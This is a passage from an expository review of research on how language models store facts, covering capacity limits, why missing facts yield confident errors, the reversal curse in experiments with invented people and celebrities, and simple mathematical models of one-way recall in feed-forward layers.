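| Allen-Zhu and Li, biographies only | 100 | 1 bit per parameter |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, one part useful text to seven parts junk | 1,000 | about 0.8 bits per parameter |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, one part useful text to seven parts junk | 100 | about 0.05 bits per parameter |
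| Gu and colleagues, 410 million parameters, 40% biographies | about 100 | 80% accuracy |
| Gu and colleagues, 410 million parameters, 20% biographies | about 200 | accuracy near zero |
| Gu and colleagues, 70 million parameters, 20% biographies | about 3,000 | accuracy near zero |

The most informative comparison is between the two rows for the 410-million-parameter model, which recalled almost none of the facts when it saw them twice as many times but they made up half as large a share of the text. Within one collection of text, a fact's count and its share rise together, so document counts like Kandpal and colleagues' can't separate their effects.

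The 70-million-parameter model also had enough nominal capacity for the 320,000 biographies Gu and colleagues used with it. At about 47 bits each, the biographies would need 15 million bits, while the model would have 140 million at 2 bits per parameter. To explain why it learned almost none of them, Gu and colleagues compare training to packing a knapsack, where space should go to whatever is worth most per unit.

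Suppose a model has capacity *M*, and its loss on web text falls as *A* × *M*^(−γ), where *A* and γ are constants. One more bit spent on web text then saves about *A*γ × *M*^(−(γ+1)). One more bit spent on a fact saves an amount equal to the fact's frequency *f* in the whole mix. The fact is worth storing only if *f* is larger, which puts the threshold at

*f* ∝ 1/*M*^(γ+1), approximately.

The jump was sudden because all the biographies in the main experiments were equally common, so they crossed the threshold together. Pan and colleagues saw a similar pattern with equally common biographies, where the loss stayed nearly flat up to a critical model size and then dropped sharply. Their theorem also implies the same relation between the exponents, because the cutoff frequency falls as *C*^(−*s*) and the loss as *C*^(−(*s*−1)).

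Gu and colleagues tested the formula on 10,000 biographies with unequal frequencies, which made up 1% of the mix. They measured γ as 0.283 on the web text, so the threshold exponent should have been 1.283. They observed 1.152, so doubling a model's size lowers the threshold frequency to about 45% of its previous value. They also found that the popularity needed for 60% accuracy on PopQA generally fell as model size increased in the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, all from 2023 and 2024.

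Another possible explanation is that training on common material can overwrite rare facts, as Badhe and colleagues note. If web text weakens a fact between exposures more than each exposure strengthens it, training for longer at the same ratio won't help, and larger models might forget more slowly. Gu and colleagues' theory doesn't cover this possibility because it assumes a fully trained, optimal learner. The close match between the two exponents is some evidence for their explanation, since overwriting gives no obvious reason to expect that exponent. But both effects may occur, and in either case the fact's share of the text is what matters.

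The theory also suggests two ways to teach a model more facts without enlarging it. Gu and colleagues first discarded some of the biographies while keeping the mixing ratio fixed, so that the remaining ones appeared more often. For the 410-million-parameter model, accuracy rose from near zero to 23.5% when they kept a quarter of the biographies and to 39.8% when they kept 56.25%. When they kept 62.5%, each biography was again too rare, and accuracy fell back to near zero.

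Their second method was to add shortened versions of real Wikipedia biographies that gave only a name, a birth date and an occupation. Because these versions are shorter, each fact can appear more often in the same number of tokens. When the short versions amounted to 30% of the tokens in the original biographies, the number of facts learned increased 20-fold.

In an earlier study, *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found that larger models reproduced more of their training text word for word, and that models were more likely to reproduce passages with more duplicates in the training data. Models also reproduced more when prompted with a longer stretch of the original text, so short prompts missed some of what they had memorised.

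In a large model trained on web text, rare facts compete for space with everything else that reduces the loss, including grammar, common knowledge and style. The model can therefore have too little space for a rare fact even if its weights aren't full of facts. Rarer facts become worth storing when the model is larger or when there is less competition from other text.

### Why missing facts produce confident wrong answers

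Limited space explains why a model would lack a fact, but not why it would confidently name the wrong mother instead of giving no answer. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) shows that confident errors can be the best use of limited memory.

They consider a model that has to judge whether a statement is one of *n* known facts. The facts are arbitrary and very sparse among all the plausible statements, and every other statement counts as false. The model gives each statement a score between 0 and 1, and the loss is the code length of the correct label. Guo and Li prove that the memory needed per fact is

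KL(μ_K ‖ μ_N),

where μ_K is the distribution of scores for facts and μ_N the distribution for false statements. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how many bits of evidence an average fact's score gives that it is a fact.

For any given level of error, the arrangement that uses the least memory gives every fact the same high score. Most false statements get a score of 0, but a fraction *q* of them get the same score as the facts. This takes log₂(1/*q*) bits per fact, so at 10 bits per fact, one false statement in 1,024 scores as high as a fact.

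To see why this saves memory, suppose the entry for "Tom Cruise's mother" contains a 10-bit code calculated from her name instead of the name itself. The right name always matches the code, but a wrong name matches by chance one time in 1,024. If there are a million possible names, nearly 1,000 wrong ones will match, and the stored code can't be used to tell them apart from the right one.

Suppose the memory has to shrink by a tenth. It could drop a tenth of its facts, or it could shorten every code from 10 bits to 9, which loses no facts but raises the share of wrong names that match from about 0.1% to 0.2%. Scoring those wrong names lower than the right one would take more bits, because a difference in score is information about which name is right.

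A model can still make fewer false claims by rejecting more facts. Under Guo and Li's formula for yes-or-no judgements, a model with 9 bits per fact can accept every fact and one false statement in 512. With the same 9 bits, it could instead accept only half the facts and about one false statement in a million. Changing how cautious a model is therefore reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and reducing both requires more memory.

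To test the theorem, Guo and Li trained tiny models to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. The models gave most other strings low scores, but gave some scores as high as those of the strings they were trained to recognise. By comparing the distributions of scores, Guo and Li found that the models used about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for their level of error. They also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained model, on 10,000 book numbers or random ID numbers, and the excess was 14% to 22%. Pretraining made the model learn faster but didn't noticeably improve the trade-off between information and error.

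These models learned from statements labelled true or false, which is not how a chatbot learns to name someone's mother. The theorem also gives every fact equal weight, so it doesn't predict which facts a model will remember worst. But it fits well with Pan and colleagues' cutoff. If a model stores no bits about a fact, it has no information that favours the right name over other plausible ones.

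Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, add rules to this picture. In their setting, some facts are arbitrary and others follow from rules. For example, if Alice's father is Bob and Bob's mother is Carol, then Carol is Alice's grandmother. They divide the information that a model holds about its training data into three parts:

- the rules
- the arbitrary facts, given the rules
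- a record of which examples happened to be in the training data

The third part adds no information about the world, but it still takes up space. If the model accepts every arbitrary fact, the share of false statements it also accepts depends on how many bits are left for those facts. With 10 million bits for a million facts, that share is at least about 1 in 1,024. If rules take up 3 million of those bits, the minimum rises to 1 in 128.

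Rules can also save space, because a model that has learned the grandmother rule doesn't need a separate record of Carol and Alice. But in Xu and colleagues' experiments, adding rules while keeping the number of training examples fixed led to more false statements about arbitrary facts at a given model size. Larger models made fewer of these errors. The evidence is qualitative, since Xu and colleagues did not measure the three parts directly, and their theory doesn't determine how training divides the space.

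### What "Learning is Forgetting" measured

Conklin and colleagues found that OLMo2 7B discards information during training, but that result doesn't necessarily show this kind of selection in a large model. They measured internal states, and a state can lose information about an earlier word even if the weights hold many facts about the thing that word names.

To compare how efficiently models' internal states compress text, Conklin and colleagues divided the information the states hold about the following text by the information they hold about the preceding text, *I*(*Y*;*Z*)/*I*(*X*;*Z*). Late in training, models with fewer than 7 billion parameters struggled to compress much. Across six families of open models, a higher ratio correlated with better scores on six benchmarks.

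However, their method couldn't have detected most individual facts, because it described the surrounding text by at most four consecutive tokens, and "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" is longer than that. They also didn't break down recall by how often a fact appeared. The evidence that models with limited space lose rare facts therefore comes mainly from the experiments with invented biographies.

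### The same budget spent on one-way links

Even if limited space makes models lose rare facts, it would make a store of one-way links lose them too. The calculation and cutoff in Pan and colleagues' formula stay the same if *i* stands for a one-way link from a cue to an answer, and *p*ᵢ for how often that cue comes before that answer in the text.

The experiments don't decide between the two readings either. Gu and colleagues gave models a person's name and asked for an attribute, and Allen-Zhu and Li calculated capacity from attributes that belong to a name. Xu and colleagues gave models the first entity and the relation, and scored their predictions of the second. A store of one-way links could produce all of these results. Guo and Li's models evaluated whole strings, so their test had no direction.

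The four weights in the earlier example show where the readings do differ. Suppose the weights belong to two facts, each stated in both orders. Eight sentences mention Tom Cruise before his mother and one mentions her first. Four sentences mention Dante before Florence and two mention Florence first. Assume that a two-way record takes no more bits than a one-way link.

On the relational reading, the two orders count together, so the facts have weights of 9 and 6. The best split of 3 bits is 2 for Cruise's mother and 1 for Dante's birthplace. On the directional reading, there are four separate links with weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the best split is 2, 1, 0 and 0. Cruise's mother again gets 2 bits and Dante's birthplace gets 1, so both stores would do equally well on forward questions.

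On reverse questions, the relational store would do as well as before, while the directional store would have no stored links to use. If the limit rose to 6 bits, the directional store would use 1 bit for the link from Florence to Dante but still none for the link from Mary Lee Pfeiffer to her son, even though Cruise and his mother appear together in the text more often than Dante and Florence.

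## What happens when a model is asked for a fact in reverse?

If a model's weights link the parts of a fact in only one direction, the model should fail at a reverse question unless some training text stated the fact in reverse order. This is hard to test with ordinary web text, which often states well-known facts in both orders, and outsiders rarely know how often. Researchers have therefore invented facts so that they can choose the order.

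Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known experiments of this kind and gave the failure its name in *The Reversal Curse*. The models they tested, mainly GPT-3 from 2020 and Llama-1 from 2023, are now old, but the basic result still holds for newer models trained the same way. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a billion-parameter model on facts in one order only and report near-zero success on reverse questions in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*.

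### Invented people and their descriptions

Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 make up names and descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". They randomly assigned the pairs to three groups of 30. The training sentences always gave the name first in one group and the description first in another. Pairs in the third group appeared in both orders, in separate documents, to help the model learn that such sentences work both ways. Each pair had 30 wordings per order, which made 3,600 short documents.

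The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 on these documents, meaning that they continued the training of a finished model, and tested it with wordings it had not seen. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, got these scores:

| Order in training | Given the description, asked for the name | Given the name, asked for the description |
|---|---|---|
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name first | 0.0% | 50.0% |

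The 50.0% score is partly due to the exact-match requirement, because a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. The fairest comparison is between the two scores in the middle column, because both come from the same kind of question and facts were assigned to groups at random. Changing only the order of name and description in the training sentences reduced accuracy from 96.7% to zero, below the 3.3% expected from picking one of the group's 30 names at random.

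A model that scores zero could still have learned a faint link between the description and the name, too weak to make the right name its top answer. To check, Berglund and colleagues gave the model a description and compared the probability of the right name with that of a random wrong one. They did this for four sizes of GPT-3, with three training runs each, and found no statistically significant difference in any of the 12 runs. With only 30 facts, the tests could have missed a small effect. But a faint link would have raised the right name's average log-probability, and in 11 of the 12 runs it was slightly lower than the wrong name's. In compression terms, the description did not measurably reduce the number of bits needed to encode the right name.

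Other training settings didn't help, and neither did the 30 facts that appeared in both orders. With a larger dataset of 100 facts per group, each worded 100 ways, the smallest GPT-3 got 99.9% of names right when the description had come first in training, and still none when the name had come first.

Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, repeated the experiment on the same invented people. Two Llama models scored 67% and 59% when given a name and asked for the description that followed it, but both scored 0% in reverse. The researchers also tested GLM, which can learn either by predicting the next token or by filling in blanks with text visible on both sides. It scored 0% in reverse with next-token training and 74% to 88%, depending on its size, with blank-filling. The training sentences therefore contained enough information to answer the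 reverse questions, and the failure depends on how the model learns from them. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, likewise found that reverse recall requires training in which the model has to predict the entity that came first.

### The same fact in the prompt

Models can infer "B is A" from "A is B" when "A is B" is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-3 models three worked examples and an invented statement, then asking for the statement in reverse. Every size of model got between 96.7% and 100% right, including the smallest, with 350 million parameters. That smallest model could not get from B to A when "A is B" had appeared only in training.

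The failure is one of prediction as well as logic. As Berglund and colleagues point out, people often vary the order of a sentence, so a text collection that contains "A is B" is more likely to also contain "B is A". A model that had fully learned this pattern would raise the probability of the second sentence after training on the first, and so encode it in fewer bits. GPT-3 had presumably seen many such pairs before fine-tuning, yet it didn't apply the pattern to the new facts.

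Berglund and colleagues also tested whether the effect extends beyond names and descriptions. They fine-tuned Llama-1 models on instructions about how to answer questions. One dataset used the form "Answer *question* with *answer*", for example with a question about a favourite childhood book and the answer "Charlotte's Web". The other used the form "Answer with *answer* when you see *question*". Each dataset covered 1,100 question-answer pairs, and for 1,000 of them it also included the question followed by its answer, as an example of following the instruction.

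On the remaining 100 pairs, all the models got over 80% right when the instruction had put the question first, and under 7% when it had put the answer first. Berglund and colleagues think the correct answers in the second case were probably due to chance. The right answers were related in meaning to the questions, so a model could sometimes pick the right one just by choosing a suitable answer from its training data.

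### Facts learned from the start of training

In an earlier part of their *Physics of Language Models* series, from 2023, Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 of their invented people. This avoided the possible objection that fine-tuning on a few thousand sentences is unlike the long training in which models learn most of what they know. Each biography began with the person's name, and the reverse questions gave some or all of the person's attributes and asked for the name.

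Some of these questions had several right answers because many people share a birth date. But the full set of attributes carries far more than the roughly 17 bits needed to identify one person among 100,000. Allen-Zhu and Li also made the task easier by training the models on reverse questions and answers for half the people and testing them on the other half, so the models could learn what kind of answer the questions required.

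Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on biographies, then asked them to name a person from that person's attributes. Accuracy was close to zero, even on the easiest task, which gave every attribute and asked only for a first name. On forward questions, which gave the name and asked for an attribute, models trained on five varied biographies per person averaged over 96%. Reverse accuracy stayed close to zero with 50 times as many people and models 5.5 times larger. It rose only when the researchers rewrote the biographies so that some attributes came before the first appearance of the name.

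It matters whether the attribute comes before the name's first appearance. In one version of the data, every sentence began with the person's full name, so the name in the second sentence came after the attribute in the first. This did not help the model answer reversed questions, probably because it could predict the second mention by copying the first, without learning to infer the name from a birth date. If so, a count of how often Pfeiffer comes before Cruise in web text should exclude documents where Cruise's name has already appeared.

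Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that generative models cannot recall a fact in reverse unless the training data contain it in that order. Their experiments support this for models of modest size trained on artificial text. GPT-5's high reverse recall in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* doesn't refute their conclusion, since GPT-5's training text may well contain many of those facts in both orders.

### Which training sentences affect an answer

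*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) looks for the effect of word order in models of up to 52 billion parameters with ordinary pretraining. An influence function estimates how much the probability of an answer would change if a particular passage had carried slightly more weight in training. It is calculated from the trained weights, without retraining the model.

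The researchers first noticed the effect in real text. For the sentence "The first President of the United States was George Washington", they measured influence on the last two words. The most influential passages consistently had a phrase like "first President of the United States" before Washington's name, not after it.

They then made up a test sentence, "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff", and calculated how much various training sentences would raise the probability of the name. Rewordings that kept the name at the end had a strong influence. Sentences that put the name first had some influence, but much less.

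Grosse and colleagues tested where that remaining influence came from by removing the words about the presidency from the sentences that began with Pfaff's name. The influence barely changed, so it came from the presence of the name "Zorald Pfaff", which makes that name more likely everywhere, not from the link between Pfaff and Astrobia. The result was the same for a second made-up sentence, about the composition of a substance called gleem.

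Translation showed a similar pattern. When the task was to translate English into Mandarin, the 100 most influential passages mostly had English text followed by its Mandarin translation. Grosse and colleagues report that swapping the order of the two languages reduced the influence at least tenfold. In one example they print, the influence fell less, from 0.116 to 0.030, but that is not far above the 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone.

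These results complement the fine-tuning experiments because the models learned from realistic text. However, influence functions only estimate the effect of small changes near the final weights. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that a full training run could produce links in both directions through processes the method doesn't capture.

### Celebrities and their parents

The best-known example of the reversal curse involves celebrities and their parents. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the mother and father of each of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb. It named the parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. For each pair, they then asked GPT-4 to name a child of the parent, and it named the celebrity 33% of the time. For example, GPT-4 could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Cruise as her son.

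The paper also gives a figure of 28% for the same task. The researchers asked each question ten times, with some randomness in the answers, partly because the model might name another of the parent's children. The 33% is the share of pairs for which at least one of the ten answers was right. The 28% is apparently the average share of right answers, which is the measure the paper uses for GPT-3.5. If so, GPT-4 was right about 85% of the time on the pairs it got right at least once, so it was fairly consistent about which children it could name.

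The 79% covers all the pairs, but the 33% covers only those for which GPT-4 had already named the parent. On those pairs, the comparison is 100% against 33%. This selection makes the gap look larger because it leaves out any pairs for which GPT-4 could name the child when given the parent, but not the parent when given the child.

GPT-4's developers may also have trained it not to reveal information about private individuals, which would most affect questions about little-known parents. Berglund and colleagues therefore tested Llama-1 models that had not been trained as assistants. These models were also much better at naming the parent than the child, so privacy training can't be the whole explanation.

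The wording of the question and the names involved also matter. In a LessWrong post about the paper, *LLMs trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A"*, Berglund and colleagues note that GPT-4 can sometimes name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son when prompted differently. They expected it to fail reliably on less famous celebrities whose surname differs from their parent's, such as the actor Gabriel Macht. A shared surname leaves fewer possible children to choose from, so some of GPT-4's right answers may have been guesses.

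Berglund and colleagues call their conclusions from this experiment "somewhat tentative" because they did not know what was in GPT-4's training text. They suspect that it contained few sentences in which the parent came before the celebrity. But "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" also starts from a very famous name, while the reverse question starts from a name that few documents mention. GPT-4 might have failed because the name in the question was rare, regardless of the order in which the training text gave the two names.

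### Common and rare names

He, He and colleagues (2025) studied this difference in frequency in *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, using OLMo2, a family of models whose training text is public. They counted how often names appear in Dolma, an 11-terabyte collection of text used to train OLMo models. They then took facts from Wikidata, a public database, choosing relations that read the same both ways. For example, if Ann is married to Bob, then Bob is married to Ann, so swapping the names changes their order in the question but not the relation.

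The model did not have to produce a name. It saw both names in a question such as "Is Ann married to Bob?" and answered yes or no. The table shows how often OLMo2-32B said yes to true facts that paired a name with over 100,000 mentions with a less common one:

| Mentions of the less common name | Spouses, common name first | Spouses, less common name first | Siblings, common name first | Siblings, less common name first |
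|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 70.9% | 45.0% | 78.6% | 67.5% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 76.8% | 58.9% | 84.4% | 79.6% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 75.2% | 66.2% | 84.3% | 83.6% |

The model recognised the fact more often when the common name came first, and the gap shrank as the other name became more common. When both people had over 100,000 mentions, the order of the names made no significant difference (66.6% against 67.3% for spouses). The order in which Wikidata recorded the fact didn't matter. For marriages that Wikidata listed with the rare name first, the model still recognised 66.4% when the question put the common name first, compared with 42.1% when it put the rare name first. The gap also varied by relation, and was always under 3 percentage points for places that border each other.

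In most of Berglund and colleagues' pairs of celebrities and parents, one name is more common than the other, so we would expect some gap between the two questions. Given He and colleagues' evidence, we can't attribute a gap in real-world facts to word order without checking how common the names are.

However, He and colleagues do not show that frequency is an alternative to word order. They suggest that common names tend to be the subjects of sentences, and that subjects usually come first. If so, text about a famous person and an obscure spouse mostly puts the famous name first, and one-way links would produce the pattern in the table. Two equally famous people would more often appear in both orders, which would explain why the gap disappears for them. Separating the explanations would require counting how often each *pair* appears in each order, but He and colleagues counted each name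 on its own.

The test also differs from a reverse question because it gives the model both names. The model only has to recognise the link, which may be easier than finding a missing name. The reported scores also cover only true facts, so a model that was more likely to answer yes when a famous name came first would produce the same pattern without having any more information about the marriage.

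A rare cue doesn't necessarily make a question harder. Suppose 100,000 documents mention Tom Cruise and 100 mention Mary Lee Pfeiffer, all of which also mention him. Anyone with an accurate two-way record of which names appear together would find the reverse question easier, because her name always appears with his, while only one in 1,000 of the documents that mention him also mentions her. Rarity explains GPT-4's failure only if the model makes poor use of names that are rare in its training data, which is plausible but a further assumption.

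### How far the invented facts escape the objection

The difference in frequency can't explain the results with invented people. Berglund and colleagues made up both the names and the descriptions, and each fact in the two test groups appeared equally often. Names and descriptions both worked as cues when they had come first in training, so neither was too unfamiliar for the model to use. In the experiment with instructions, both versions used the same kind of test question and differed only in the order within the instruction.

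In Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, the forward questions had the rarer cues. A forward question started from a name that belonged to one person, while a reverse question started from cities, universities and employers that each appeared in many biographies. If rare cues were the main problem, the forward questions should have been harder, but the models could answer those and not the reverse ones. The comparison isn't perfect, because the combination of attributes that identifies someone is as rare as the name.

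Allen-Zhu and Li also tested GPT-4 with cues that are about equally common. They gave it a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice* and asked for either the next sentence or the previous one, using 2,873 pairs of neighbouring sentences. The two cues are about equally common because every complete copy of the novel contains both sentences of a pair. GPT-4 produced the next sentence 65.9% of the time and the previous one 0.8% of the time.

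This is strong evidence of one-way recall in a large model trained on real text, but it concerns the wording of a book rather than a fact about the world. Even a relational record could leave out the order of a novel's sentences. People also find it harder to recite a poem or the alphabet backwards, though Berglund and colleagues know of no human case as stark as the models' total failure in their experiments.

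GPT-4 did much better with the Bible, where it could often find the preceding verse by writing down the given verse's number, subtracting one and recalling the verse with the new number. Bible texts print verse numbers both before and after the verses, so the model could use orders that appeared in training to go from verse to number and from number to verse.

The results on invented facts show that word order alone can cause complete failure when training never includes the reverse order. We can't tell from them how much of GPT-4's gap on celebrities comes from word order, because real text probably contains at least a few sentences that name the parent first. Rarity may also worsen the effect of word order. If the parent is named first in a fifth of the documents that state a fact, a fact with 1,000 documents has 200 in that order, while a fact with 10 has only two.

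Berglund and colleagues suggest using entity linking like that of Kandpal and colleagues to find facts that a model's training text states in only one order. If researchers then compared forward and reverse questions about facts whose two names are equally common, the rarity of the cue could not explain any remaining gap.

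## Why does next-token training produce one-way recall?

In the experiments with invented facts, changing the order of the training sentences reduced recall from nearly perfect to zero. A model small enough to work out by hand shows how that can happen.

### A model with four names

Suppose a model's vocabulary consists of four names: Cruise, Pfeiffer, Dante and Florence. Given one name as a cue, the model predicts which name comes next. Its weights form a matrix *W* of scores, with a column for each cue and a row for each answer. The model converts the scores in the cue's column into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. All scores start at 0, so each answer initially has a probability of 1/4 and takes 2 bits to encode.

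We now train the model on "Cruise, Pfeiffer". A step of gradient descent changes each score in Cruise's column by the step size times the difference between the outcome (1 for Pfeiffer, 0 for the other names) and the current probability. With a step size of 1, Pfeiffer's score rises by 1 − 1/4 = 0.75 and the other three each fall by 0.25.

| Answer | Cue: Cruise | Cue: Pfeiffer | Cue: Dante | Cue: Florence |
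|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | −0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pfeiffer | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dante | −0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Florence | −0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Pfeiffer now has a probability of 48% after Cruise, and encoding her name takes 1.07 bits instead of 2. Further steps bring the probability close to 100%. But the reverse question uses Pfeiffer's column, which is still all zeros because the model never used it to predict this text. Cruise's probability after Pfeiffer therefore stays at 25% however long we train. Berglund and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-3, where a description did not make the right name measurably more likely than a wrong one.

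### What the result depends on

In this example, each name has a one-hot vector, with a 1 in its own position and 0 everywhere else. To see what happens with other vectors, write *a* for Cruise's vector, *b* for Pfeiffer's, and *m* for the average of all the answers' vectors, weighted by their current probabilities. The score for answer *y* given cue *x* is *y*ᵀ*Wx*, and a training step of size η changes the matrix by

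Δ*W* = η (*b* − *m*) *a*ᵀ.

The step changes the score of answer *y* for any cue *z* by η × *y*·(*b* − *m*) × (*a*·*z*), where *a*·*z* is the dot product of the trained cue with *z*. Distinct one-hot vectors are at right angles, so *a*·*z* is zero for every cue except Cruise.

Real models represent far more tokens than their vectors have dimensions, so the vectors can't all be at right angles, but random vectors with 4,096 dimensions nearly are, with typical overlaps of about 1/64 of their length. Training on one cue therefore has only a small effect on other cues, and that effect favours the wrong answer. Training on "Cruise, Pfeiffer" raises Pfeiffer's score when the cue is Cruise, and also when the cue resembles Cruise. If all four vectors overlap equally, the model becomes slightly more likely to answer "Pfeiffer" when the cue is Pfeiffer, while Cruise's score falls by as much as Dante's.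 Cruise's score rises relative to Dante's only if Cruise's vector is more similar to Pfeiffer's than Dante's is.

Training could produce that similarity if it also moved the names' vectors, as in Noroozizadeh and colleagues' geometric memory, where links are equally strong in both directions. One-way recall therefore follows only if the vectors are fixed and nearly at right angles, and the matrix between them can change in one direction without changing in the other.

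Real transformers have trainable vectors as well as matrices, so we can't predict their behavior from this calculation alone. But Noroozizadeh and colleagues still had to train on links in both directions, so updating the vectors doesn't reliably produce two-way recall.

### Keys and values in a real model

A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information from one position in the text to another, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. The feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of the weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write the output of such a layer, leaving out a constant term, as

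FF(*x*) = Σ *f*(*x*·*k*ᵢ) *v*ᵢ,

where *x* is a vector that represents the text so far and *f* typically sets negative numbers to zero. Each pair of vectors *k*ᵢ and *v*ᵢ forms one memory. The key *k*ᵢ determines which inputs activate the memory, and the value *v*ᵢ is what the memory adds to the output.

We can write our small matrix in the same way, with the cue as the key and the answer as the value. A memory with Cruise as its key and Pfeiffer as its value raises Pfeiffer's score when the input is Cruise. It doesn't respond when the input is Pfeiffer, even though it contains her vector, because the layer compares inputs only with keys.

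Geva and colleagues examined a 16-layer model that had 65,536 of these memories and was trained on Wikipedia text. For each of 160 keys, they collected the 25 training passages that activated it most strongly and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. Some keys responded to a particular last word, others to a topic such as television shows.

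The researchers then converted each value into a ranking of next tokens. In the upper layers, the top token matched the actual next token of the key's strongest training passage up to 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.0004% for a random token. For example, one value favoured the word "part", and 92% of the 50 passages that most activated its key continued with that word, as in "owing in large part". In the lower ten layers, the match rate was close to zero.

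Some memories therefore link a cue to what followed it in the training text, which is consistent with the directional reading. But 3.5% is a small share, and a typical input activates hundreds of memories per layer. In at least 68% of cases, a layer's top prediction differed from that of every memory in it. Geva and colleagues also did not test recall of facts in either direction, so their results support the general form of the mechanism more than any claim about where a particular fact is stored.

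Researchers still describe feed-forward layers this way. For example, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares these memories with sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to break a model's internal states into simpler parts.

*Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) describes a version even closer to our four-name model. One matrix replaces the feed-forward layer, and its score for token *u* given token *v* is the logarithm of the probability that *u* follows *v* in the text. The design relies on nearly orthogonal vectors. If Cruise never follows Pfeiffer in the text, the matrix gives Cruise no support as an answer to Pfeiffer.

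A feed-forward layer could also store another memory with Pfeiffer as the key and Cruise as the value. Whether it does depends on the model's training.

### What training does to the reverse direction

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* that ordinary training can fail to develop the reverse link even when the model sees many other facts in both orders. Their simplest model uses a single matrix like *W* and random, fixed vectors. It learns pairs such as an author and a book. Every pair but one appears in both orders, and the remaining pair appears only with the author first.

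Let *L* be the loss on the training text and *R* the loss when the model has to name the author of the last book. For any small ε above zero, if the vectors have enough dimensions, then with high probability

*R*(now) / *R*(start) ≥ (*L*(now) / *L*(start))^ε

throughout training. With ε = 0.01, for example, reducing the training loss to a thousandth of its initial value leaves the reverse loss at 93% or more. The proof requires many dimensions, but the researchers found in experiments that a number on the order of the logarithm of the vocabulary size was enough.

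They also analyse a one-layer transformer trained on three-token sentences. In these sentences, one arrow token stands for a relation such as "is the parent of" and another stands for its inverse. As training continues, the probability of the right answer to a forward question approaches 1, but for a reverse question it never exceeds 1/*M*, where *M* is the vocabulary size.

However, this transformer cannot use the arrow. Zhu and colleagues follow earlier work in assuming that the last input token does not attend to itself, and in these sentences that token is the arrow. The prediction depends only on the first entity, so the model could not learn from any number of examples that one arrow is the inverse of the other. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether a less restricted transformer would learn this.

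Zhu and colleagues trained a 24-layer transformer on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 pairs in one order only, and repeated this with ten random seeds. The model learned the training sentences almost perfectly but did no better than chance when asked about the 60 pairs in reverse. When it was given one entity, its score for the partner was high for every direction that had appeared in training and close to zero for the missing directions. Depth alone didn't produce two-way links in this experiment, although the entities were single tokens with no other meaning and only 140 pairs appeared in both orders.

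The result is different when a model is trained to fill in randomly hidden words using the text on both sides. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in a one-layer model, hiding A in "A is B" during training strengthens the link from B to A. Next-token training also predicts A, but only from the text before it, which doesn't include B.

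### Adding sentences that seem to say nothing

Ma and colleagues show that next-token training can produce some reverse recall without reversed sentences. They begin with a theorem about why reverse recall normally fails. Their one-layer transformer stores links in a matrix that is the product of two smaller sets of weights, so a change to one link can affect others. They use one-hot vectors for people, fix the attention weights, and make the vector for "wife" the negative of the vector for "husband".

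Many matrices fit the training sentences equally well, but gradient descent is more likely to reach some than others. Building on earlier work, Ma and colleagues show that in their setting it favours matrices with a small nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values. When this norm is small, a few repeated patterns usually account for most of the matrix.

If the training text contains only sentences like "Alice's husband is Bob", the favoured matrix has zeros throughout the block that would link husbands to their wives. The model therefore gives every wife the same score when asked for Bob's wife, so it can't single out Alice. It can still narrow the answer to wives because the vector for "wife" is built in as the opposite of the vector for "husband".

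Ma and colleagues then add an "identity bridge" of sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob". These sentences give no information about who is married to whom, but the researchers prove that with them, the favoured matrix gives the right wife a higher score than any other answer.

A two-by-two matrix of scores shows why. Its columns are the cues Alice and Bob, its rows are the answers Alice and Bob, and *g* is the score for answering "Alice" to "Bob". Fitting the forward sentence requires a score of at least 1 for answering "Bob" to "Alice". Fitting the identity sentences requires the same for answering "Alice" to "Alice" and "Bob" to "Bob".

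| Training sentences | Alice's row | Bob's row | Nuclear norm | Smallest when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 0, *g* | 1, 0 | 1 + \|*g*\| | *g* = 0 |
| Forward and identity | 1, *g* | 1, 1 | √(4 + (1 − *g*)²) for *g* from 0 to 1 | *g* = 1 |

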